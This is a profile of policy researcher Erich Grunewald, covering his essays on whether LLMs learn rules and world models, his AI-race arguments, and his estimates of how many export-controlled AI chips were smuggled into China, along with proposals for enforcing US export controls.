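# Erich Grunewald on AI chip smuggling and the enforcement of US export controls

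## Grunewald's career, his essays on AI and the chip controls he studies

Erich Grunewald studies how restricted AI chips reach China and how the United States could stop more of them. He works on the compute policy team of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. "Compute" means the computing power available for training or running AI models. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for those tasks. Since October 2022, the best of them have fallen under US export controls, which forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so.

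Grunewald came to policy from engineering. The biography accompanying his *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), an article on gaps in the export rules, lists a bachelor's degree in computer engineering and a master's in interaction design from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and earlier work as a software engineer. He joined IAPS in 2023 and also edits The Substrate, a newsletter on AI hardware. He has also kept a blog and reposted many of its essays on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites whose users worry a good deal about advanced AI. In much of his later work, he estimates quantities that nobody can observe well, as he was already doing on the blog.

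### Against LLM Reductionism

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is roughly the next word. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, many critics held that LLMs are "just" autocomplete, look-up tables or pattern matchers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that LLMs only match patterns and lack models of the world. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT as rephrasing the web, and the linguist Emily Bender called LLMs "stochastic parrots". Grunewald responded to these critics that March in *Against LLM Reductionism*, noting that he was no expert in machine learning.

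He gives away a good deal at the start. LLMs do contain parts that detect patterns. Nearly all their training text comes from the internet, and it shapes everything they write. They map inputs to outputs, as a table does, and they often memorise. What he rejects is a set of further beliefs that come in with the word "just":

- LLMs only learn more elaborate tricks and never get better at problems unlike their training data.
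- They memorise, and never infer rules or causes.
- Nothing interesting happens inside them.
- They do nothing except optimise next-token prediction.
- They cannot produce anything new, or form and carry out a plan.

He thinks some items on this list are false of at least some LLMs, and he is unsure about others. He also thinks nobody knew enough in 2023 to be confident in any of them.

Grunewald's discussion of memorisation starts with Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022), who gave Google's PaLM model extra training on technical texts and got it to solve about half the problems in MATH, a set of hard competition problems. To check for memorisation, they searched the training data for the 100 problems on which the model did best and found none of them. Rewording problems or changing the numbers did not hurt performance, and the model's solutions did not resemble the reference solutions except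 where the answer was very short. This is decent evidence of general skill, though, as Grunewald says, nobody examined the model's internals to find the rule it was using.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) did open one up. They trained a tiny network, with about 200,000 parameters by Grunewald's count, to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrap around to zero as hours do on a clock. The network soon got its training examples right and for a long time failed on everything else. Then its error on unseen sums dropped to almost nothing, a pattern that researchers call grokking. Inside, Nanda and colleagues found a working algorithm. The network turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113, and combines two angles with the school identity

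cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum. It had already memorised its training answers, but it went on to find this rule because the training method penalised large weights, and so penalised a compact rule less than a memorised table. Grunewald also cites a 422-parameter network that learned a clever method for binary addition.

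He also cites sudden jumps in ability. Olsson and colleagues (2022) saw a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt jump during training, and arithmetic ability has jumped as models grew larger. This is his weakest evidence, as he partly acknowledges, because scores on a task with no partial credit will seem to jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made that case at length a month later in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

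Grunewald counters Marcus's claim about missing world models with an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022). They trained a small language model only on move lists from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation in the middle of a game, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which shows that the model uses the representation. Several papers had found traces of colour concepts in ordinary language models, and Grunewald takes these findings as a hint of the same thing on a larger scale.

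Grunewald answers the "autocomplete" objection with a conceptual argument. Training rewards any habits that improve prediction, and those habits need not be about prediction, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced creatures who use contraceptives. He imagines breeding 100,000 isolated chimpanzees for a trillion years, allowing only the 1% who are best at guessing the next word of internet texts to reproduce. Their descendants might well know a great deal about people and be good at reasoning. He calls this very speculative and grants that the metaphor is faulty.

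The evidence establishes that this kind of network *can* learn rules and world models, but not how often large models do so, which was still an open question. The two experiments that reveal a mechanism used small models trained on one narrow task, and the MATH result concerns a real LLM but shows only behaviour. Grunewald knew how easy it was to overread such evidence. He had taken one experiment, in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, as near-proof of human-like concepts. Then he learned that the edit did not work in reverse, and that the model did not recognise the famous tower in Rome as the Eiffel Tower.

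### Objections, and what later experiments found

A LessWrong reader objected that next-token prediction does little to make a model learn exact rules, since LLMs trained on vast amounts of computer code still could not reliably multiply four-digit numbers. Grunewald partly concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that addition makes up a tiny share of an LLM's training data, so a general rule for it has to compete for space with everything else the model stores.

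On the EA Forum, a reader defended the reductionists as people reacting, perhaps overreacting, to hype. The reader's example was the Monty Hall problem, a famous puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. ChatGPT could solve the standard version, which has many worked solutions online, but it failed a trivial version with transparent doors, even though it noticed the change. Grunewald agreed that LLMs might be more impressive than capable, and that the typical Twitter user probably overrated them. He pointed the reader to a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones.

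Grunewald also expected GPT-4 to be able to tell what "it" refers to in "The cat fed the kitten because it was hungry", which ChatGPT had trouble with. ChatGPT could already do this for "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow". Two critics had used this kind of sentence in 2021 to show the limits of neural networks. Readers who tried such sentences soon after GPT-4's release got mixed results. One saw GPT-4 fail in ChatGPT while Microsoft's Bing passed, and another found that asking "are you sure about your answer?" often fixed a mistake. Later models handle such sentences routinely.

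A better test of whether LLMs can plan came in 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computations inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it wrote rhyming couplets (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Before starting the second line, the model already represented candidate rhyme words such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The claim that LLMs cannot plan is therefore false. Grunewald had guessed in a footnote that an LLM could form a plan in its early layers and carry it out in later ones, but he left open whether any did. The plan in the couplets covers a whole line of text, which is more than he had suggested.

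The evidence on arithmetic is mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three mid-sized LLMs represent numbers on a helix and add them by something close to the rotation trick in Nanda's toy network, which strongly and directly supports Grunewald's view. But Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), traced LLM arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each apply to certain ranges or digits. Lindsey's team found a mixture in Haiku, where one pathway estimates the rough size of a sum and another gets the last digit from something very like a look-up table, so the reductionists were right about one part of the mechanism but wrong to treat it as the whole.

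The idea that AI models learn world models has faced the strongest challenges. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets well, but when they trained it to output the forces on the planets, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity. Their Othello models tended to group together different boards that allow the same next moves. These findings fit what Grunewald wrote, that models would represent the world imperfectly and wherever doing so helps prediction, but they should lower confidence that Othello results generalize. They don't establish a limit on what the much stronger models of 2026 can do.

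### A forecast, and an argument about distraction

William Eden had predicted an "AI winter", a period in which enthusiasm and funding collapse. He thought AI was too unreliable and inscrutable, not profitable enough, and unlikely to improve much because of hardware limits. In *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (27 March 2023), Grunewald put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining it as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment.

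The definition is useful here because sentiment changes faster than spending. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) described a chill in the industry and asked whether a winter would follow, while spending on data centres soared. Investment has not come close to halving in any year since the essay. This favours Grunewald over Eden, but only weakly, because a forecast of 25% would look just as good so far and the window is still open. The boom has also made the threshold easier to reach, since investment could now halve and remain well above its 2023 level.

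Readers of *The Prospect of an AI Winter* suggested other possible causes of a winter. One on the EA Forum thought that money and data would both run short. Spending on the largest training runs had grown about tenfold every two years, which would mean $100 billion runs by 2032, three times Google's research budget at the time. This is a good argument for slower growth, but a much weaker one for a 50% fall. A commenter on LessWrong noted that strict limits on AI research for safety reasons would also be a kind of winter.

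Later in 2023, Grunewald examined the complaint that talk of extinction from AI draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. The complaint had spread after two open letters that spring warned of extinction, and people on both sides asserted their views without checking them. He looked at new policies, search traffic, the social media followings of AI ethics advocates, the funding of groups that work on present harms, and the history of environmentalism, and found little sign of distraction. Such data cannot show whether attention to present harms would have grown even faster without the letters, so the essay mainly shifts the burden of proof to those who claim there is a trade-off.

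When an EA Forum post urged funders to give more to animal welfare, Grunewald agreed that the cause is underfunded but objected that the post never argued that giving to it is cost-effective. He expects technology to help animals eventually, once alternatives to meat become cheap and good. He also thinks a superintelligence aligned with human values could help people improve those values.

### Risk, racing and government

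In May 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, explained why it would campaign bluntly for a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that diplomatic half-measures would not get strong enough laws. In the discussion under the post, Grunewald asked about drawbacks such as a backlash or political polarisation. He attributed his disagreement to a difference in worldview. He had "longer timelines", was "less doomy" and had more hope of forceful government intervention, so he thought a strategy that raises the variance of outcomes was probably bad. This reasoning is sound, because a gamble is much less appealing to someone who thinks governments may well act than to someone who expects to lose anyway.

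His hope rests partly on the possibility that an AI accident would prompt a change in policy. In another LessWrong exchange, he said that to do so, an incident would have to cause major damage, be publicly known, be clearly caused by an AI system, and leave enough time to respond. He thought such incidents were quite plausible and a forceful response highly likely, though he allowed that the response could also be incompetent.

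He disagrees with many safety advocates about racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argued against the idea that democracies should rush to build AGI before China does. Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because nobody knows how to control AGI, so both sides lose no matter who finishes first. Grunewald replied that if China will race regardless, racing can still be the best choice for a self-interested United States, even if AI takeover is highly likely.

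A little algebra (not his) shows why. Let *p* be the chance that AGI escapes control, whoever builds it, and *q* the chance that China builds it if the US holds back. Takeover costs the US *T*, a controlled Chinese AGI costs it *C*, a controlled American one is worth *W*, and no AGI counts as zero. If the US is sure to win any race it enters, racing beats restraint when

(1 − *p*)(*W* + *qC*) > (1 − *q*)*pT*.

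If China is certain to race, *q* is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so racing is the better choice for any *p* below 1. With *T* = 100, *W* = *C* = 10 and a 50% chance of takeover, the US should race if *q* is above about 0.82.

So Grunewald is right about the simple game. But the game leaves out Tegmark's main point, which is that racing makes each side cut corners. If that adds *d* to the chance of takeover, then with the same numbers, and with China certain to race, racing stops being the better choice once *d* exceeds about nine percentage points. Grunewald raised complications of this sort in his comment. He asked whether a bigger lead gives the front-runner room to be careful, whether takeover is likelier in one country than in another, and whether rivals can cooperate while they compete, as the US and the Soviet Union sometimes did. He didn't estimate the size of these effects,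 and whether racing is the better choice depends on them.

The same reasoning underlies his support for chip controls. After the Trump administration partly lifted them, alesziegler argued in a quick take on the EA Forum that easing them was good. If superintelligence is near, alesziegler wrote, the world needs a joint pause, and hostile measures destroy the trust a pause requires. If it is far off, treating China as an outcast state in one area weakens its incentive to behave well in others. Grunewald replied that easing might or might not be best for someone who wants only a joint pause. But he thought it much more likely that there would be no pause, in which case the controls give the US slack that it can hopefully use to improve safety. He also thought that superintelligence built in the US would probably be safer and reflect better values. They agreed on roughly where they differed: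 alesziegler feared that controls "poison the well" for a later deal, while Grunewald doubted that easing them unilaterally would make a deal much more likely.

The "one hopes" in that reply matters, because nothing obliges American companies to use a lead to be cautious. The argument also depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* weighs the advantage that controls preserve against the damage they do to other American interests, such as market share abroad. On that view, a supporter of controls who expects superintelligence to be far off has more to justify.

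### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls. BIS claims authority even over foreign-made chips if they depend on US technology, such as those Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan.

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that passed both a processing threshold and a communication threshold. The processing threshold was 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The communication threshold was 600 gigabytes per second of data exchanged with other chips, a speed that matters because training a large model means splitting the work over thousands of chips. The same package restricted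 chip-making equipment and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

The controls restricted only chips that met both tests. Nvidia, which had a large business in China to protect, slowed the links on its A100 and H100 without reducing their processing power, and sold the modified chips there as the A800 and H800.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
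| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | licence needed from October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | free until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | free until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | designed to fit the October 2023 rule |

The H800's slower links were a modest handicap. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the chips. Grunewald tried a few requests on V3 and judged it solid, though slightly worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

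BIS closed the gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, so that processing power alone could trigger the licence requirement. It also added a measure of processing power per square millimetre of chip, which stops sellers from splitting one strong chip into several weaker ones. Sellers now had to notify BIS before exporting chips in a lower band, which started at a score of 2,400 for large chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores just under 2,400. It has about a seventh of the H100's processing power but more and faster memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users.

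The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Singapore and Malaysia were not among those countries, so a company there with no Chinese parent could buy H100s without a licence. BIS had no routine way of learning where the chips went next.

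## How many chips are smuggled into China

Smuggling here means moving controlled chips into China in breach of US export rules, usually through a third country. Nobody has counted the chips that arrive this way, so Grunewald has built models to estimate the number. His central estimates are a few hundred chips for 2023 and about 140,000 for 2024. Smuggling almost certainly grew a great deal between those years, but the 2024 figure depends heavily on how many chips a typical seller moves in a year, which is poorly known.

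### Two forecasts from October 2023

Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips would reach China in 2023, and were 95% confident that the number would be between 25 and 5,000. They had little evidence beyond a Reuters report of vendors who could easily get small numbers of A100s and a video on Chinese social media of someone with four H100s. A low number made sense while Chinese companies could still legally buy the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Aird thought people smuggled chips mostly because those legal chips were in short supply.

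Their forecast for 2025 assumes that actors linked to the Chinese state set out to smuggle chips on a large scale and that the US takes no new measures against them. Under those assumptions, the actors would get about 5,500 chips (95% interval 150 to 200,000), with about a 20% chance of getting more than 25,000, roughly enough to supply one leading AI lab.

Grunewald and Aird modelled two smuggling routes. In the shell-company route, many firms with no real business each buy a few chips from Nvidia's distributors in third countries. In the cloud route, a few companies buy chips in bulk from Nvidia or from server makers and send most of the chips to China. These companies rent out computing power, but they exist mainly to smuggle.

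For the cloud route, the report assumes that two companies each buy 8,000 chips a year and divert 80% of them, and that about 2% of those are lost on the way. That comes to a little under 13,000 chips, close to the published median of 14,000 (900 to 210,000). For the shell-company route, the report starts with 21 distributors, 60% of which will sell to a shell company at any given time. It assumes 1.7 times as many distributors by 2025, with three shell companies buying from each and 100 chips a year per shell company. After losses, these central values multiply to about 6,300 chips. The published median is 1,500 (10 to 190,000), and the listed inputs don't explain the difference.

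The overall estimate of 5,500 chips lies between the estimates for the two routes. It was deliberately lowered because large-scale smuggling seemed likely to be harder in practice than it looks. Cost seemed unlikely to be much of an obstacle, since the shell-company route was estimated to add about 14% to the price of an H100 and the cloud route less than 2%.

Three weeks later Grunewald published a second forecast with Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), they wrote that a concerted effort could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips into China a year. They later made the forecast more exact, giving a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024.

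The CNAS figure is more than double the IAPS figure, probably because it comes more directly from simulating the two routes, without the same discount. BIS had also banned the A800 and H800 between the two papers, which made smuggling more worthwhile. The different years don't explain the gap, because the IAPS report expected volumes to rise over time, which would make the 2024 figure lower than the 2025 one. The difference between 5,500 and 12,500 is small compared with the range of the simulations' results, which ran from hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands.

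### The estimate for 2024

Large-scale smuggling started sooner than Grunewald had expected. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a House committee that there was no public evidence of it before October 2023, but that industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) sets out four lines of evidence. First, smuggling has a precedent, since traders in China and Hong Kong shipped about $570 million of US chips to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions, up from $51 million a year earlier. Second, Chinese developers have a motive, since the best banned chip was about seven times as good for training as the best one China could legally import, and they had trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese chips. The precedent and motive make smuggling likely but don't show how many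 chips are smuggled. The paper bases that estimate on the other two lines of evidence, press investigations and online listings.

Journalists had described an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million and another deal worth $103 million. A Chinese start-up founder told the Financial Times that China had more than 100,000 H100s. Buyers paid little more than the US price and waited weeks rather than months, which suggests a plentiful supply. Grunewald and Fist also cite the arrest of three men in Singapore over $390 million of servers shipped to Malaysia, though it was unclear at the time whether Malaysia was their final destination.

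The authors then searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Of these, 57 offered servers, which typically hold eight chips each, and 75 offered single chips. Some sellers gave their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-chip listings. Applying those averages to every listing gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400,

hence the paper's figure of about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. This is weak evidence of quantity. Only some sellers stated their stock, some listings were probably fake, and two brokers can advertise the same servers. Stock on one date is also a different thing from a year's imports. On the other hand, the largest deals would probably never appear on a public marketplace. The authors themselves take the listings mainly as a sign that the market exists.

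Their main estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, a way of multiplying numbers that are known only roughly. The modeller gives each input a range and decides which values in it are more likely. A computer picks a value for each input at random, multiplies them, and records the result, repeating this many thousands of times. The results show which values are common and which are rare, and half of them lie above the median.

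For the shell-company route, the inputs are the number of vendors in China (38 to 150) and the average number of chips each sells per month (17 to 1,000). Three possible draws show how the totals spread out:

| Draw | Vendors | Chips per vendor per month | Chips per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 50 | 30 | 18,000 |
| Middle | 75 | 130 | 117,000 |
| High | 110 | 500 | 660,000 |

The middle draw uses the geometric mean of each range, which is about 130 for sales per vendor (17 to 1,000). Most of the spread comes from sales per vendor, where the top of the range is almost 60 times the bottom.

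For the cloud route, Grunewald and Fist assumed that one to ten companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40% to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the shell-company route operated on a large scale in 2024 and a 20% chance that both routes did. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong. The resulting median estimate is about 140,000 chips, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

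They also compared the smuggled chips with the other computing power China acquired in 2024, from Nvidia's H20s and Huawei's Ascend chips. Their median estimate was that smuggled chips supplied 10% of the training compute, with a range of 1% to 40%. The median was lower for inference (running finished models), at 6%, because the H20 is relatively good at that work. The comparison counts 750,000 to 1.1 million Ascend chips that Huawei *could* assemble from parts made in Taiwan. If Huawei assembled fewer by the end of the year, smuggled chips made up a larger share of the computing power China could use.

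### Whether the evidence supports 100,000 chips

Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests" that smugglers brought at least 100,000 chips into China in 2024. Elsewhere they call this "more likely than not", which fits their model much better. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the model's 90% range as about 17,500 to 780,000 chips. A skewed distribution with that range and a median of 140,000 puts only about 60% of the probability above 100,000.

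The estimate depends heavily on how many chips each vendor sells. Grunewald and his coauthors find that news reports imply an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, which is the bottom of the range in their model. The midpoint is closer to 1,600. With 75 vendors, 200 chips each would come to 15,000 chips rather than 117,000.

They go higher because single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips show that a few large sellers can raise the average considerably, and because professional smugglers may escape journalists' notice altogether. But they also grant that reporters are more likely to notice big orders, which is a reason for a lower average. The evidence does not settle where in this wide range the average lies, and the headline figure is almost proportional to it.

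The number of vendors is better supported, though still uncertain. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers advertising banned chips and verified 25 of them. Using only those 25 and the middle sales figure lowers the total to 39,000 chips. Sellers also have a motive to exaggerate their stock and sales. If one vendor buys from another before selling to a customer, a model that multiplies vendors by sales counts the same chips twice.

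The marketplace searches and press reports don't independently support the simulation, because they supplied its inputs. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that the result is an extrapolation from known cases. They also think their method understates the difficulty of smuggling, because it involves looking for ways smuggling could succeed. The 2023 IAPS report lowered its estimate for that reason, but the 2025 model mostly just includes a 5% chance that its framework is wrong.

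Claims about scale can also get larger as they are repeated. Grunewald and Fist write that The Information interviewed eight smugglers and tracked several large cases. Allen's testimony describes the same reporting as covering eight networks that each gave evidence of transactions worth more than $100 million.

Grunewald's public estimates have varied too. In May 2025, a month before the CNAS paper, The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reported his estimate that smuggled chips made up between one-tenth and one-half of China's training capacity in 2024. The paper's median estimate is one-tenth, the bottom of that range. The Economist paraphrased him and did not explain what "capacity" included, so he may have been using a different comparison. The paper is the better source for his view because it shows its assumptions.

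Nvidia has pushed back publicly without offering its own estimate. It says it insists that its customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions", and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Grunewald and Fist reply that Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, whose products may pass through several distributors and resellers, and that exporters have limited knowledge of these networks and little incentive to learn more. This is a good answer, because Nvidia could follow the rules and dislike smuggling and still not know how much of it goes on.

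Grunewald and Fist's argument about Singapore, which accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue after a sharp rise, is weaker. They argue that Singapore and its neighbours could hardly need so many chips, since founders had started only 300 AI companies across Southeast Asia from 2013 to 2024. Nvidia says that it merely invoices many customers through Singapore, and that chips shipped there made up less than 2% of its revenue. Grunewald and Fist mention this in a footnote but don't rebut it. Start-ups are also a poor measure of demand, because big cloud companies buy most AI chips. The Economist reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle had all set up data centres just across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where Chinese firms legally rent capacity. So the Singapore sales are a reason to investigate, but add little to the estimate.

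### Estimates from 2026

The research group Epoch AI published a larger total in April 2026. In Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, so a newer chip such as Nvidia's B200 counts as about two and a half. The total also covers 2025, when the US briefly banned the H20 as well and gave Chinese buyers another reason to smuggle. Matching the years and units makes the estimates look much closer:

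| Year and unit | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | 140,000 | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total, H100-equivalents | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

(The 136,000 is Epoch's more exact version of the 140,000 median. Epoch's yearly medians don't add up to its total because medians of skewed distributions generally don't.)

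Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. For the resale method, which covers the market inside China, it multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as in the shell-company route. It then added an allowance for chips that buyers import without a broker, which gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The diversion method starts outside China, with alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted that total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

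The other estimates agree with Grunewald's partly because they draw on his work. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of vendors, and its usual range for sales per vendor, from Grunewald and Fist, who also gave feedback on Epoch's work. ChinaTalk adopted their 2024 number and projected 2025 from there. If Grunewald and Fist overestimated sales per vendor, so did everyone who used their range.

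The diversion method is a more independent check, but its central assumption is weak. It assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling, so it counts each credible case as roughly four. Epoch based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is similar. Epoch's range for the detection rate is 10% to 80%.

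Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed them on to China, although the indictment specifically describes only $510 million of servers arriving there. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch estimates that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China. The other ten cases total fewer than 30,000 chips.

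ChinaTalk's estimate shows how much one case can matter. News of the Supermicro allegations raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

If the allegations are true, bulk buying matters more than Grunewald and Fist assumed when they gave the cloud route only a 20% chance of operating on a large scale in 2024. In the 2023 report, Grunewald and Aird expected far more chips to come from bulk purchases than from small ones, which fits the allegations better, but their estimate of volume now looks too low. Epoch's figure of 280,000 chips for 2025 is above their 95% interval for that year, and ChinaTalk's 216,000 is slightly above it. They were fairly close on supply, since they assumed that Nvidia would make 5 million advanced chips a year and the company expected to sell more than 6 million in 2025. They underestimated the share that smugglers could divert, though they were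 writing before BIS banned the A800 and H800.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data for individual transactions instead of using a model. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the price the universities paid, about $30,000 a chip, the shipments would contain about 440 chips.

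Together that is around 500 chips, about 0.1% of Epoch's total. C4ADS counted only chips that the records name explicitly, and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade. It also traced Megaspeed's ownership and found possible ties to China, which make the missing chips more suspicious but don't show where they went. The transactions are good evidence that smuggling continued despite the controls, but they don't show whether tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of chips are smuggled each year.

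## Why enforcement fails and what Grunewald would change

According to Grunewald, smuggling succeeds because chips pass through several companies before reaching their final user, and each company checks little beyond its own customer. US law gives these companies no strong reason to look further. That leaves the checking to BIS, which is too small to do it.

### Who checks whom

Nvidia designs the chips, and Grunewald and Fist report that it has 80% to 95% of the market. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell buy most of the chips and sell the finished machines to big users directly, or through distributors and resellers. Nvidia often joins negotiations over large orders, but it may know very little about where small ones end up.

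Some chip companies do more than the law requires. They verify customers' addresses, audit distributors' sales and forbid resale by contract. Grunewald and Fist think these measures help but won't cut smuggling dramatically, because most of it probably happens after the distributor has sold the chips.

A smuggler only has to look like an ordinary customer. The Information uncovered a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s in which a Malaysian broker helped a company in eastern China set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the chips there for some weeks, in case Nvidia sent inspectors, before they went to China. A shell company like this costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, but investigating one can take years.

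A cloud company that serves as a front is even harder to catch, because it has a real data centre and real customers to show an inspector. Grunewald and Aird described this scheme to an export enforcement expert, who thought it could go unnoticed for years. Nvidia would not break US law by supplying such a company in a country where sales need no licence.

Grunewald and Fist also argue that companies do best under the current rules by carrying out the minimum checks and learning as little as possible beyond them. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the company knew about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate red flags and chips are then diverted.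 Grunewald and Fist cite this advice, but none of their six recommendations would change how BIS treats companies' knowledge of violations, which is odd because so much of their diagnosis depends on it.

BIS has fewer than 600 employees to police all sensitive US exports, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. It had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and, as of May 2024, reportedly two Mandarin speakers. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also limit what it can investigate inside China.

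Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers' profits from just three reported cases were more than twice the yearly enforcement budget, which would put those profits at over $110 million. The comparison shows how profitable smuggling is, but not how much of it another $110 million in enforcement spending would stop.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Supermicro's co-founder over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of servers. They say the co-founder worked with an unnamed company in Southeast Asia and a "rotating cast" of brokers. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identifies the unnamed company as a Bangkok firm with a key role in Thailand's national AI effort. Bloomberg's sources say Alibaba is suspected of being one of several end customers, but neither the charges nor the suspicions have been proven in court.

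The paperwork for the servers named a buyer in Southeast Asia. An inspector could visit that buyer and compare the serial numbers on the machines with those on the invoice. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* describes how the accused allegedly prepared for such an inspection. Someone used a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number stickers and moved them to dummy servers that had never been switched on. The real servers had already left for China in unmarked boxes.

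If the allegations are true, a founder of the server maker helped defeat the checks, which is worse than the situation Grunewald and Fist describe, in which sellers mostly fail to look. Their first recommendation in 2025 was for chip companies and distributors to strengthen their due diligence on buyers and on where the goods go. Such checks do little good if the people selling the servers are part of the scheme. Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called the case a clear failure of industry self-policing and asked Congress for stronger due diligence laws. Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* that the company says it is cooperating with law enforcement. Supermicro had an earlier export case over Iran.

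### From a chip registry to location checks

In 2023 Grunewald mainly proposed a chip registry. Anyone who exported a controlled chip, or passed it on abroad, would tell BIS its serial number, its new user and the building where it was supposed to be. BIS would then check randomly chosen chips, either by visiting them or by having their owners mail them in.

A surprisingly small sample is enough. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips has gone missing, the chance that *n* random checks all land on chips that are still in place is

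(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 10,000 chips out of a million are missing, *f* is 1%. Grunewald and Aird write that BIS would need to check 500 chips to be 90% confident of noticing. By this formula, about 230 would be enough, and 500 would give more than 99% confidence, so the proposal would cost less than they suggest. But the formula assumes that inspectors can tell a real chip from a fake one. The alleged sticker-swapping would probably fool an inspector who only read labels, though inspectors could test chips sent to them by post.

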